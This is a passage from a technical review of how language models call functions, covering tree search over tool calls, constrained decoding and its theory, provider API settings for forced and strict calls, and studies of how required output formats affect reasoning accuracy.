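| Pass rate | One tool | Several tools, same category | Several tools, same collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 37.8% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| ReAct agent, repeated | 49.4% | 49.4% | 34.6% | 44.5% |
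| Depth-first search | 58.0% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

Search helped most on tasks that needed several tools. In the main experiments, it raised GPT-4's pass rate from 57.2% to 71.1%, and ChatGPT with search reached 64.8%, higher than GPT-4 without it. A pass means that the agent completed the task within its budget. There was no fixed answer key because the APIs' responses change over time, so ChatGPT judged the results, and its judgments matched those of human judges 87.1% of the time.

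Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Their system, LATS, remembers how well each branch has done so far and chooses the next one to explore by

V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the average value of branch s, N(s) and N(p) are the number of times the program has visited the branch and its parent, and w sets how much to favour less-visited branches. Take w = 1 and a parent with 12 visits. A branch with value 0.6 and ten visits gets about 1.10, and a branch with value 0.5 and two visits gets about 1.61, so the program tries the second. It then runs five actions from that point, has the model score the results, continues the most promising one to the end and updates the values along the path. After a failure, the model writes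 a note on what went wrong, which it can read in later attempts.

On 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% correctly and a ReAct agent 32%. Running the ReAct agent 250 times and taking the best result raised its accuracy to 42%. Without the model's scores, LATS answered 37% correctly.

A major limitation of these numbers is that the test environment told the agent whether each answer was right, so the search could stop after a correct answer and try again after a wrong one. Every method with repeated attempts had this help, so the comparison among them is fair, but an agent working on a real question would not have it. Successful searches also used about 173,000 tokens per question on average.

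LATS's programming results are better evidence for practical use, because the agent got its feedback from tests that a model had written. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% with LATS and 56.9% with ReAct. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7%, slightly more than the 91.0% solved with Reflexion, a simpler method in which the agent retries after reading notes on its own failures.

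A search can also take place inside a single function call. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi et al., 2025) treats choosing the function and filling in each argument as separate steps, and trains a small model to score them. The scorer judged 99% of steps correctly on held-out data, making it far more accurate than the general-purpose scorers in the text-to-SQL study.

The gains were still modest. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of whether models pick the right function and arguments, the average rose from 82.8% to 85.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 88.7% to 89.5% for one with 7 billion. Some other ways of using the extra computation, such as ordinary beam search over tokens, made the models perform worse.

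Lin and colleagues got better results by proposing more options at each step and keeping only a few, and they recommend that developers "explore more but retain less". In a maths solution, the model can correct an early mistake later, but a function call with the wrong name stays wrong whatever arguments follow. A program that keeps many candidates therefore uses most of its computation on calls that can't be corrected.

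### Actions that cannot be undone

Backtracking is easy in text because the program can delete the failed steps from the prompt and the model continues without them. Zhou and colleagues rely on this, and they list as a limitation that LATS assumes the agent can return to an earlier state.

If the agent on the revenue task can also email a report, a search that runs five actions from each point might send five reports. Abandoning four of the branches doesn't unsend their emails.

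A less visible problem arises when a branch changes the data. If one branch "corrects" West's revenue in the database from 30 to 33 million, every branch that runs afterwards reads 33 million. Unless the program also restores the database, the scorer compares branches that used different figures, and the program can't detect the mismatch.

A developer can limit the search to functions that only read data, or run each branch on its own copy of the database. The developer can also score the proposed actions before running any of them, but this gives up the main advantage of searching over calls, which is that the scores can be based on results. Search inside a single call, as in ToolPRM, avoids side effects during the search because nothing runs until the call is complete.

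### Reasoning models already search

A reasoning model can try an approach, run into a problem and start again within one trace. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted such traces into trees. They split each trace into thoughts at cue phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and used a language model to label each thought as a continuation, exploration, backtrack or check.

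They then trained a classifier to predict from the tree's shape whether the final answer was right. Across five reasoning models, it was on average 5.6 points more accurate than a classifier that used only the trace's length. Wrong answers were associated with too much branching and with too little, such as jumping several steps ahead.

More search within the reasoning trace seems to help. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models with larger search trees won more often in a game tournament. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. But Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to ideas it has already explored instead of trying new ones, and that reasoning beyond a certain length can lower its accuracy.

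An outside program could in principle force a model out of such a rut. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPER*, tried several search programs on a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family, with comparable computation for each method:

| Method | AIME 2024 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Vote over complete traces | 83.3% |
| REBASE tree search, 8 branches | 80.0% |
| REBASE tree search, 16 branches | 83.3% |
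| ETS, tree search with a trained step scorer | 73.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 73.3% |

None of the searches beat the vote. Qiu and colleagues suggest that training teaches these models to write one coherent train of thought, which an outside program disrupts by cutting it into steps.

The evidence is thin. AIME 2024 is a maths competition with 30 problems, so the largest gap in the table amounts to only three problems. In the paper's main experiments, voting with the same model on the same problems scored 88.0%, which shows how much scores can vary between set-ups. Qiu and colleagues also wanted to justify their own method, which works with complete traces.

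Choosing among finished traces leaves the reasoning intact and may be the better use of extra computation. Jiang and colleagues had a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 write ten answers to each of a set of hard programming problems, then used their classifier to pick one. The classifier picked a correct answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a standard reward model, which scores the finished answer.

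*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) covers tasks in which the model must find the most plausible explanation for some facts. A step-by-step search with older models of 8 and 70 billion parameters substantially outperformed GPT-OSS-120B with a vote over its answers. The search was designed for this kind of problem, so a general tree-of-thought prompt might not do as well. According to the paper, such a search is also hard to apply to reasoning models, which tend to sketch the whole solution before they start on separate steps.

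Few head-to-head tests use analytical tasks. The text-to-SQL experiments come closest, but they used CodeLlama, which is several generations old, to write the queries. The tests with reasoning models used competition maths and abductive puzzles. None of these studies compares tree search with a current reasoning model on questions like the revenue task, where the model has to look up figures, choose the right calculation and carry it out.

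## How a function call is produced and what constrained decoding enforces

A model writes a function call one token at a time, like any other text. The software around the model can restrict which tokens it writes, and providers use this to guarantee that a call fits its schema.

### One call from start to finish

The developer first describes the function. For `percent_change`, which turned the regions' revenue into growth rates, the description could be:

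```json
{"type": "function",
 "name": "percent_change",
 "description": "Growth of each value, in percent of the earlier value.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "before": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}},
     "after": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}}},
   "required": ["before", "after"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
 "strict": true}
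```

The model sees this description but not the function's code. OpenAI suggests checking whether a human intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If the description left out "of the earlier value", neither the intern nor the model could be sure which year the percentages refer to.

Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template that the API uses to put the function descriptions into the prompt. The prompt opens with a statement that the model has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the function descriptions and the developer's own instructions. The model replies in a call format that it learned in training. Claude writes lists and objects in JSON but plain strings and numbers as they are, and the API extracts the pieces with regular expressions. The JSON in a developer's log is therefore not always what the model wrote.

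After parsing, the developer's program receives the function's name and arguments as JSON, along with an ID such as `call_01`. It runs the function and sends back the result under the same ID:

```json
{"type": "tool_result",
 "tool_use_id": "call_01",
 "content": "[15, 10, 20]"}
```

The ID matters when the model makes several calls at once, for example one database lookup per region. According to Google's guide to function calling, the program can run these calls at the same time and return the results in any order, because the Gemini API uses the IDs to match each result to its call. The call to `calculate` must come later, because the growth rate to apply depends on all three lookup results.

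The model reads the function's result as text, in a format the developer chooses. If the function fails, the developer can send back the error message with a flag marking it as an error. A lookup function that returned 0 whenever the database was down would hide the failure, and the model might report that a region had no revenue.

Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes an API that keeps no memory between requests, so the developer resends the whole conversation each time. The revenue task with two calls in a row takes three requests, and the last one contains the question, the function descriptions, both calls and both results. For reasoning models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also require developers to return the earlier reasoning, or a signature that stands for it, along with the results.

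### Automatic, required and forced calls

Providers let the developer control whether the model makes a call, under slightly different names:

| What the model must do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide for itself | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| Call at least one function | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Call one particular function | the function's name | `tool` and the function's name | `ANY` with one allowed name |
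| Make no calls | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

Forced function calling covers the second and third rows. OpenAI also lets developers limit the model to some of the functions in the prompt without removing the others. This keeps the prompt identical between requests, which preserves the discount for repeated text.

A forced call suits a step where the developer knows a call is needed, such as a final `submit_answer`, but not the whole loop. If the developer left `required` on throughout the revenue task, the model would have to make another call after `calculate` returned 174 and could never write its answer as text.

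Forcing a call can also stop the model from reasoning first. *Define tools* (mid-2026) explains that the API writes the opening of the reply, so the model can't explain anything before the call, even if the prompt asks it to. Anthropic's newer primer adds that a forced call also skips thinking. A Claude model that must call `submit_answer` at once therefore has to produce 174 without written or hidden steps, and experiments on the format penalty have measured how much this hurts performance.

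Anthropic has since removed the option from Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where the settings `any` and `tool` return an error. Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting on `auto` and mark the function as strict, and they can ask for the function by name in the prompt. This guarantees that any call will fit the schema, but not that the model will make one. Results from forced calls on older Claude models are weak evidence about these newer models, which cannot be forced to make a call.

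### Strict schemas

By default, a model follows the schema only as well as its training allows. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking function takes a whole number of passengers, but the model might send "two" or "2" as text. With strict mode on, the function always receives the number 2. Strict mode also guarantees that the model calls only functions that exist.

In OpenAI's strict mode, every object in the schema must forbid extra fields and every field must be required, although a developer can make a field effectively optional by allowing it to be null. If the developer doesn't specify strict mode, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert the schema, and if that fails it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions API uses best effort by default. An evaluator who runs the same function description through both without specifying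 strict mode may be comparing a guaranteed format with an unguaranteed one.

Google's `ANY` setting guarantees that calls fit the schema. A preview setting, `VALIDATED`, gives the same guarantee and still lets the model reply in text.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions to these guarantees. The model may refuse the request, the reply may hit its length limit and break off, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. If the revenue schema listed a region as "South west", the model could return "South West", and the API would report no error. A grader that compares exact strings would then mark a correct answer wrong.

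### How the decoder blocks tokens

Strict mode works through constrained decoding. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If P(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after the text s, and A(s) is the set of tokens the schema allows at that point, the new probability is

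P′(t | s) = P(t | s) / Z(s) if t is in A(s), and 0 otherwise

where Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed tokens:

Z(s) = Σ P(u | s), summed over all u in A(s)

Suppose a model has written `{"region": "` and the schema allows three region names, each a single token for simplicity.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| South | 0.25 | 0.29 |
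| North | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| The | 0.10 | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.85, and the decoder divides each allowed probability by it, so West is still 2.2 times as likely as South. If the model had favoured South, the blocking would have made South more likely too, because a schema contains no information about which region grew fastest.

The decoder therefore guarantees the syntax but not the content. The answer `{"region": "South", "total": 159.5}` fits the schema even if the total is wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and treats it as a worse problem than broken JSON, which at least causes an error that a program can catch. The paper considers this especially true for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, because following the schema can take up much of their capacity.

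*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of eight names and give its reasoning and answer as JSON. Constrained decoding raised the share of replies in the required format from 0% to 100%, but only 1.8% of the constrained replies were correct.

A related failure can occur when developers write their own grammars, which are formal rules for what text a function accepts. OpenAI warns that an overly complex grammar can lead the model to produce long or repetitive text that follows every rule but makes no sense. Its suggested remedies include a tighter grammar, examples in the prompt and higher reasoning effort.

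### When blocking cannot lower accuracy

Researchers often blame constrained decoding for making models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can't.

Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and Y\* the correct answer, a sequence of T tokens. Without blocking, the model gives the correct answer with probability P(Y\* | x, R). With blocking, the decoder divides the probability of each token in Y\* by the total probability of the tokens allowed at that position, so

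P′(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

At each step, constrained decoding divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, Z. Z is never greater than 1, so this can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the constraint allows. The probability rises if the decoder blocks a token that had a real chance of being chosen at any step of that answer. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and writes `{"answer": 174}` with probability 0.72, but 10% of the time it begins with "The" instead. Blocking "The" raises the chance of the correct answer to 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.80.

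The formula describes a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities. The guarantee also holds when the model always takes the most likely token, as evaluators often have it do. If the model's unconstrained answer is correct and fits the schema, each of its tokens was already the most likely one and remains so after the decoder removes some of the others, so the output doesn't change.

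The theorem holds only if the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed and the schema allows the correct answer in the form the grader accepts. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

The grader's role is easy to overlook. Suppose a model starts its reply with JSON 20% of the time, and then answers without any reasoning and is right 30% of the time. The other 80% of the time it reasons in text and is right 90% of the time. If the grader accepts answers in either form, the model's accuracy is

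0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 78%

If the decoder now blocks text from the first token, the model always writes JSON, and its accuracy falls to 30%. If the grader accepts only JSON, however, blocking raises accuracy from 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% to 30%.

| The grader accepts | No blocking | Text blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text or JSON | 78% | 30% |
| JSON only | 6% | 30% |

Depending on the grader, one study could correctly report that constrained decoding lowered this model's score by 48 points, and another that it raised the score by 24. The theorem applies to the JSON-only row, where Z is 0.2 at the first token and the score is 0.06 / 0.2 = 30%. It doesn't apply to the other row because most of the answers that grader accepts are in text, which the constrained decoder can't produce.

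A developer who needs JSON can do better than 30% with two-pass formatting. If the conversion makes no mistakes, accuracy is 78% and every answer has the right format.

The same condition fails if the schema is too narrow. A developer might declare the revenue total as a whole number, which works for 174. If West had grown by 22%, the correct total would be 176.9, and the decoder would rule it out.

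If the model has to reason inside the JSON, for instance in a `reason` field before the `answer` field, the decoder also affects the reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B on a last-letter task with four names, blocking shortened the average JSON reply from 192 to 73 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues' theory gives no guarantee for this situation. Accuracy falls to zero if blocking removes all the reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and becomes perfect if only that reasoning remains. Otherwise, accuracy can rise or fall.

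Anthropic's API writes required fields before optional ones, whatever order the developer chose. If a developer puts an optional `working` field ahead of a required `total`, the model will write its reasoning after it has given the number. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The schema doesn't restrict the model's separate thinking, so a Claude model can still reason freely before it writes the JSON.

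When a developer supplies a schema for the reply, Anthropic's API adds its own formatting instructions to the prompt, which an evaluator may not notice. An evaluator who compares results with and without a schema is therefore changing both the prompt and the decoder, and can't attribute a difference to either one alone.

Constrained decoding can lower accuracy when the schema disagrees with the prompt. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Accuracy was practically unchanged when the decoder allowed only those two words, but it fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Even with the substitutes, the models mostly conveyed the right verdict.

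### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish constraints by what they rule out. A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as a JSON object with an `answer` field that can hold any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as any answer that isn't four letters long when the question has four names. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model may reason.

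The tests covered eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families. Ten worked on the problems, and the eleventh and largest converted their answers to the required format in two-pass formatting. The tasks were GSM8K, last-letter problems with four and eight names, and the AIME 2026 maths competition. The models' built-in thinking modes were off.

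Besides two-pass formatting and reasoning inside JSON, the researchers tried a method called InWriting, in which the model reasons in ordinary text, and the decoder starts to enforce the schema at the point where the model would have ended its reply. The theorem covers this method well because the reasoning is complete before any blocking begins. With four names, accuracy under InWriting was:

| Model | No blocking | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
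|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint did almost nothing because these models already wrote the short JSON answer correctly. The validity constraint helped every model, especially Llama3-8B, which had the largest gain at 17.4 points.

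In most of the corrected answers that the researchers describe, the model had reasoned correctly but copied the result badly. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". The constraint required a fourth letter, and the model supplied the missing a. Another wrote "H E N E", and the constraint removed the spaces. On GSM8K, the constraint mainly turned answers such as "28.00" into "28", which the exact-match grader could recognise.

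Part of the gain comes from a strict grader, since a few lines of ordinary code could have fixed the spaces and the decimals. The constraint was more useful with "oya", because code couldn't have known which letter was missing without reading the reasoning. It worked because the length of the answer can be worked out from the number of names. In the revenue task, the developer knows in advance that the region is one of three names, so it is worth enforcing that, but knows much less about the total.

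The paper's biggest gains came from models reasoning inside JSON, and these are harder to interpret. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K without blocking, because nearly all of its replies failed to parse, and 86.7% with it. Across the models, replies often failed because the model reasoned in text before the JSON or wrapped valid JSON in Markdown code fences. The researchers concede that developers commonly accept fenced JSON, but they reject it because the schema doesn't allow it. That is consistent, but a more forgiving parser would probably have shrunk the gain considerably.

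The reasoning constraint made the models begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K it changed scores by between -0.3 and +2.5 points, perhaps so little because the prompts had already asked the models to think step by step. On AIME 2026, three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, and Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. That fall is about two of the contest's 30 problems, and scores varied by about as much between runs, so the result doesn't show whether the sentence helps or harms. Using such a constraint also requires knowing in advance which reasoning will work, and the researchers took theirs from earlier studies.

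Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models lose accuracy when reasoning in JSON because of the prompt and the format it asks for, not because constrained decoding blocks tokens. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' work on the format penalty. The experiments used short answers, schemas with one or two fields and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they provide little evidence about schemas with dozens of nested fields, which the researchers leave to future work.

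### Which schemas a decoder can enforce, and how fast

The theorem also assumes that the decoder implements the schema correctly, which is difficult with real schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) combines 10,000 schemas from real use with the official JSON Schema test suite. It compares six systems, including Outlines, XGrammar and the services of OpenAI and Gemini, on speed, coverage of constraint types and output quality. The benchmark was a significant challenge for both the models and the decoders, and existing systems could not handle all of it.

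Anthropic's decoder currently supports lists of allowed values, nested objects and dates, but not minimum and maximum values, text lengths or schemas that refer to themselves. A developer can work around some of these limits with a text pattern, such as one that requires exactly four letters.

The decoder has to compile the schema into a grammar before it can block invalid tokens. Anthropic's API does this on the first request, which makes that request slower, and caches the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Adding or removing a function requires recompiling, but rewording a description doesn't. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so the API allows at most 24 of them per request. It also limits each request to 20 strict functions and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Anthropic recommends reserving strict mode for functions where a malformed call would cause serious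 problems.

The decoder then has to recompute the allowed tokens at every step, which takes longer for more complex schemas. If the model reasons inside JSON, the decoder does this for the whole reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that InWriting, which applies the schema only at the end, added fewer than 15 tokens per answer, while two-pass formatting nearly doubled token use because it needs a second model call. They didn't report how long blocking disallowed tokens took.

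Even with blocking, some replies didn't parse. When Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model that solved the problems, reasoned inside the JSON on the eight-name task, it produced valid JSON 93.8% of the time with blocking and 82.4% without it. The most likely explanation for the remaining failures is that some replies reached the length limit before the closing bracket, one of the exceptions Anthropic lists.

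If a schema can't express a check, developers can put it in the function. In the revenue task, if `submit_answer` returned an error for any total below the 164 million that the company actually earned, the model could correct an answer of 159.5 million. The check would still accept the other common mistake, 196.8 million.

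## What happens to reasoning inside a required format

A model that must answer the revenue task in JSON can write its working as ordinary text before the JSON, put it in a JSON field, or skip it and fill in "West" and 174 directly. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much a required format reduces accuracy. Much of the disagreement arises because studies compared different pairs of these options.

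### The dispute in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models the same problems under increasingly strict conditions. The loosest condition was free text, and the next loosest was two-pass formatting. In a stricter condition, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest condition used JSON mode, an API setting that makes the model reply in valid JSON. Each score was an average over nine versions of the prompt, and Claude 3 Haiku extracted the final answers from the replies.

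These were the scores on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Free text | Prompt asks for JSON | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | not reported |

Some of these losses came mainly from invalid output rather than poor reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K didn't parse, which accounts for most of its drop in score. When the prompt asked for JSON but didn't specify the fields, the same model scored 87.0%.

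JSON mode did even worse on the last-letter task with four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8%, Gemini 0.7% and Llama 7.6%, compared with 57% to 70% in free text. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the reasoning came too late to help.

On classification tasks, by contrast, the required format improved accuracy. Gemini chose the right diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that the format helped by limiting the possible answers.

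On 20 November 2024, .txt, a company that builds constrained-decoding software, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts weren't matched. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model to "use the tool" but named no tool, format or fields. Kurt also showed how much the free-text scores depended on the model that extracted the answers. In one set of recorded responses, a strict text pattern found the right answer 35% of the time, Claude 3 Haiku 57%, and a handful of looser patterns 61%.

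Kurt then ran Llama-3-8B on the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. With it, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on the last-letter task, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, re-tested both sides' claims and noticed that on GSM8K and the last-letter task, Kurt's unconstrained prompt also asked for JSON. Kurt had therefore measured the effect of adding constrained decoding to a request for JSON, while Tam and colleagues had mostly measured how much worse models do when asked for JSON instead of free text, so both could be right.

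With new prompts that let the unconstrained model answer in plain text, Castillo still found no real loss for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well with and without a format on GSM8K and the last-letter task, but not on Shuffled Objects:

| GPT-4o-mini on Shuffled Objects | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Function call | 79.7% | 69.5% |
| JSON mode | 81.7% | 62.6% |
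| Constrained decoding with a schema | 89.8% | 65.9% |

Worked examples widened the gap from about 5 points to 27 under constrained decoding. Castillo had tried to improve the prompts for every condition but couldn't close it.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by testing the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, GPQA Diamond, and 500 ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the model works out who has what from a list of clues.

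The table shows the average change from free text, in points, without the models' thinking modes. Claude and Grok offered constrained decoding only for JSON.

| Model | Free-text accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
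| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The first six models are open. Of their 144 combinations with a task, format and decoding method, 72 showed a statistically significant loss, 4 showed a significant gain, and 68 showed no significant difference.

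Asking for a format caused most of the open models' accuracy loss, an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding took off another 1.6. Of the 72 matched combinations tested, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it before the decoder blocked any output.

The decoder effect was larger than average on maths in JSON. There, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0 when the decoder also enforced it. SmolLM3-3B's loss rose from 11.9 to 22.8 points. The models were reasoning inside the JSON, where the theorem on token blocking gives no guarantee.

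Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was wrong, so unreadable answers alone don't explain the losses. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Their first, rule-based scoring program missed many correct maths answers in structured replies. When a language model compared the answers instead, the measured loss on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. An evaluator who scores JSON replies with a poor parser could therefore overstate the format penalty by half.

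Three of the four commercial models scored no lower when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained on ZebraLogic, apparently because the required fields led them to work through the clues more reliably. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss came from constrained decoding in formats other than JSON. On maths in XML it lost 59.4 points, and some of its answers were placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the model for structured output in JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

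They warn that four commercial models from three providers are too few for a general conclusion. They also warn against applying the results to function calls, where a schema can help make the answer correct as well as correctly formatted.

Format requests also affected writing quality. Asking for LaTeX in a single pass lowered five models' scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points, as judged by GPT-5.2. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging hardly changed this, so the markup alone doesn't explain the drop. A market analysis might therefore be less well written even if its figures are correct.

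### Schema size and forced calls

Most of these studies used two-field schemas, which are simpler than many used in practice. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) tested a much more complex one, which took 1,774 characters to describe. Before its final answer, the model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, name possible pitfalls, and give each step an operation, a result and a check.

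A longer prompt could lower accuracy by itself, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The problems were 100 of the hardest in MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | "Think step by step" | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

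The detailed instructions lowered the two smaller models' scores by 8 or 9 points, and requiring JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19 points. On GSM8K, which is much easier, no model's score dropped significantly.

Fan also varied the schema. The smallest had only an answer field, the next added one field for reasoning, and the medium one had a list of steps:

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | List of steps | Full schema |
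|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's main test but gained about 1 point on maths in Lee and colleagues' test. Much of this difference comes from the schema. Lee and colleagues used one reasoning field and one answer field, and Fan also found no loss for Haiku with a similar schema. Sonnet's 93.0% under the full schema is uncertain, because two later runs scored 60% and 63%.

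On the same problems, Fan compared several ways of getting a structured answer from GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Accuracy | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought in free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Full schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

Under the forced call, the model wrote the function's arguments with no text before them. Fan calls this a limit of the interface rather than an effect of JSON. It is the clearest evidence in these studies against making a model submit its answer through a function such as `submit_answer` before it has reasoned.

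The 10% doesn't represent the accuracy of function calls in general. In Castillo's test, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on GSM8K through function calls that included a reasoning field. Fan's printed prompts omit the function's schema, so it isn't clear how much room the arguments left for reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so in 8 of 100 replies and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 replies and also scored 57%, about the same as without the function.

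### Why accuracy falls

A required format could lower accuracy because the reply hits its length limit, because the model leaves out reasoning, or because following the format competes with solving the problem. Fan proposes the last explanation, called capacity competition. A model writing JSON has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks, field order and types with the same process that does the maths, and a model near the limit of its ability may not have enough capacity for both.

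The token limit explains nearly all of Haiku's loss in accuracy. Fan's main test allowed 2,048 tokens per reply, and under the full schema 49 of every 100 Haiku replies reached that limit before they were finished. Of those 49, 45 were wrong. Roughly 48 of the other 51 must have been right, though they were probably the easier problems. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy from 52.5% to 81.7%, and raising it to 8,192 increased accuracy to 84.0%.

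That is higher than the 80.7% Haiku scored with detailed prose in the main test. The prose control matched the content of the instructions but not the length of the replies, so it couldn't rule out that Haiku was running out of tokens. Most of Haiku's 28-point drop from prose to JSON therefore came from running out of tokens. Fan notes that a 4.7-point gap to the short chain-of-thought prompt remained at 8,192 tokens, but Haiku lost more than that when it followed the detailed instructions in prose.

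A developer could make the same mistake on the revenue task by setting the token limit so low that the reply ends before the total. The model might use several hundred tokens restating the problem, listing six revenue figures with units and roles, and checking each step before it reaches 145 × 1.2.

Missing reasoning explains the worst scores. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with the answer-only schema and 58.7% when the schema had a reasoning field. The results for forced calls and for Tam and colleagues' answer-first replies fit the same explanation. The other models did well with the answer-only schema, perhaps because Fan only asked for it in the prompt, so they could still write out their reasoning first.

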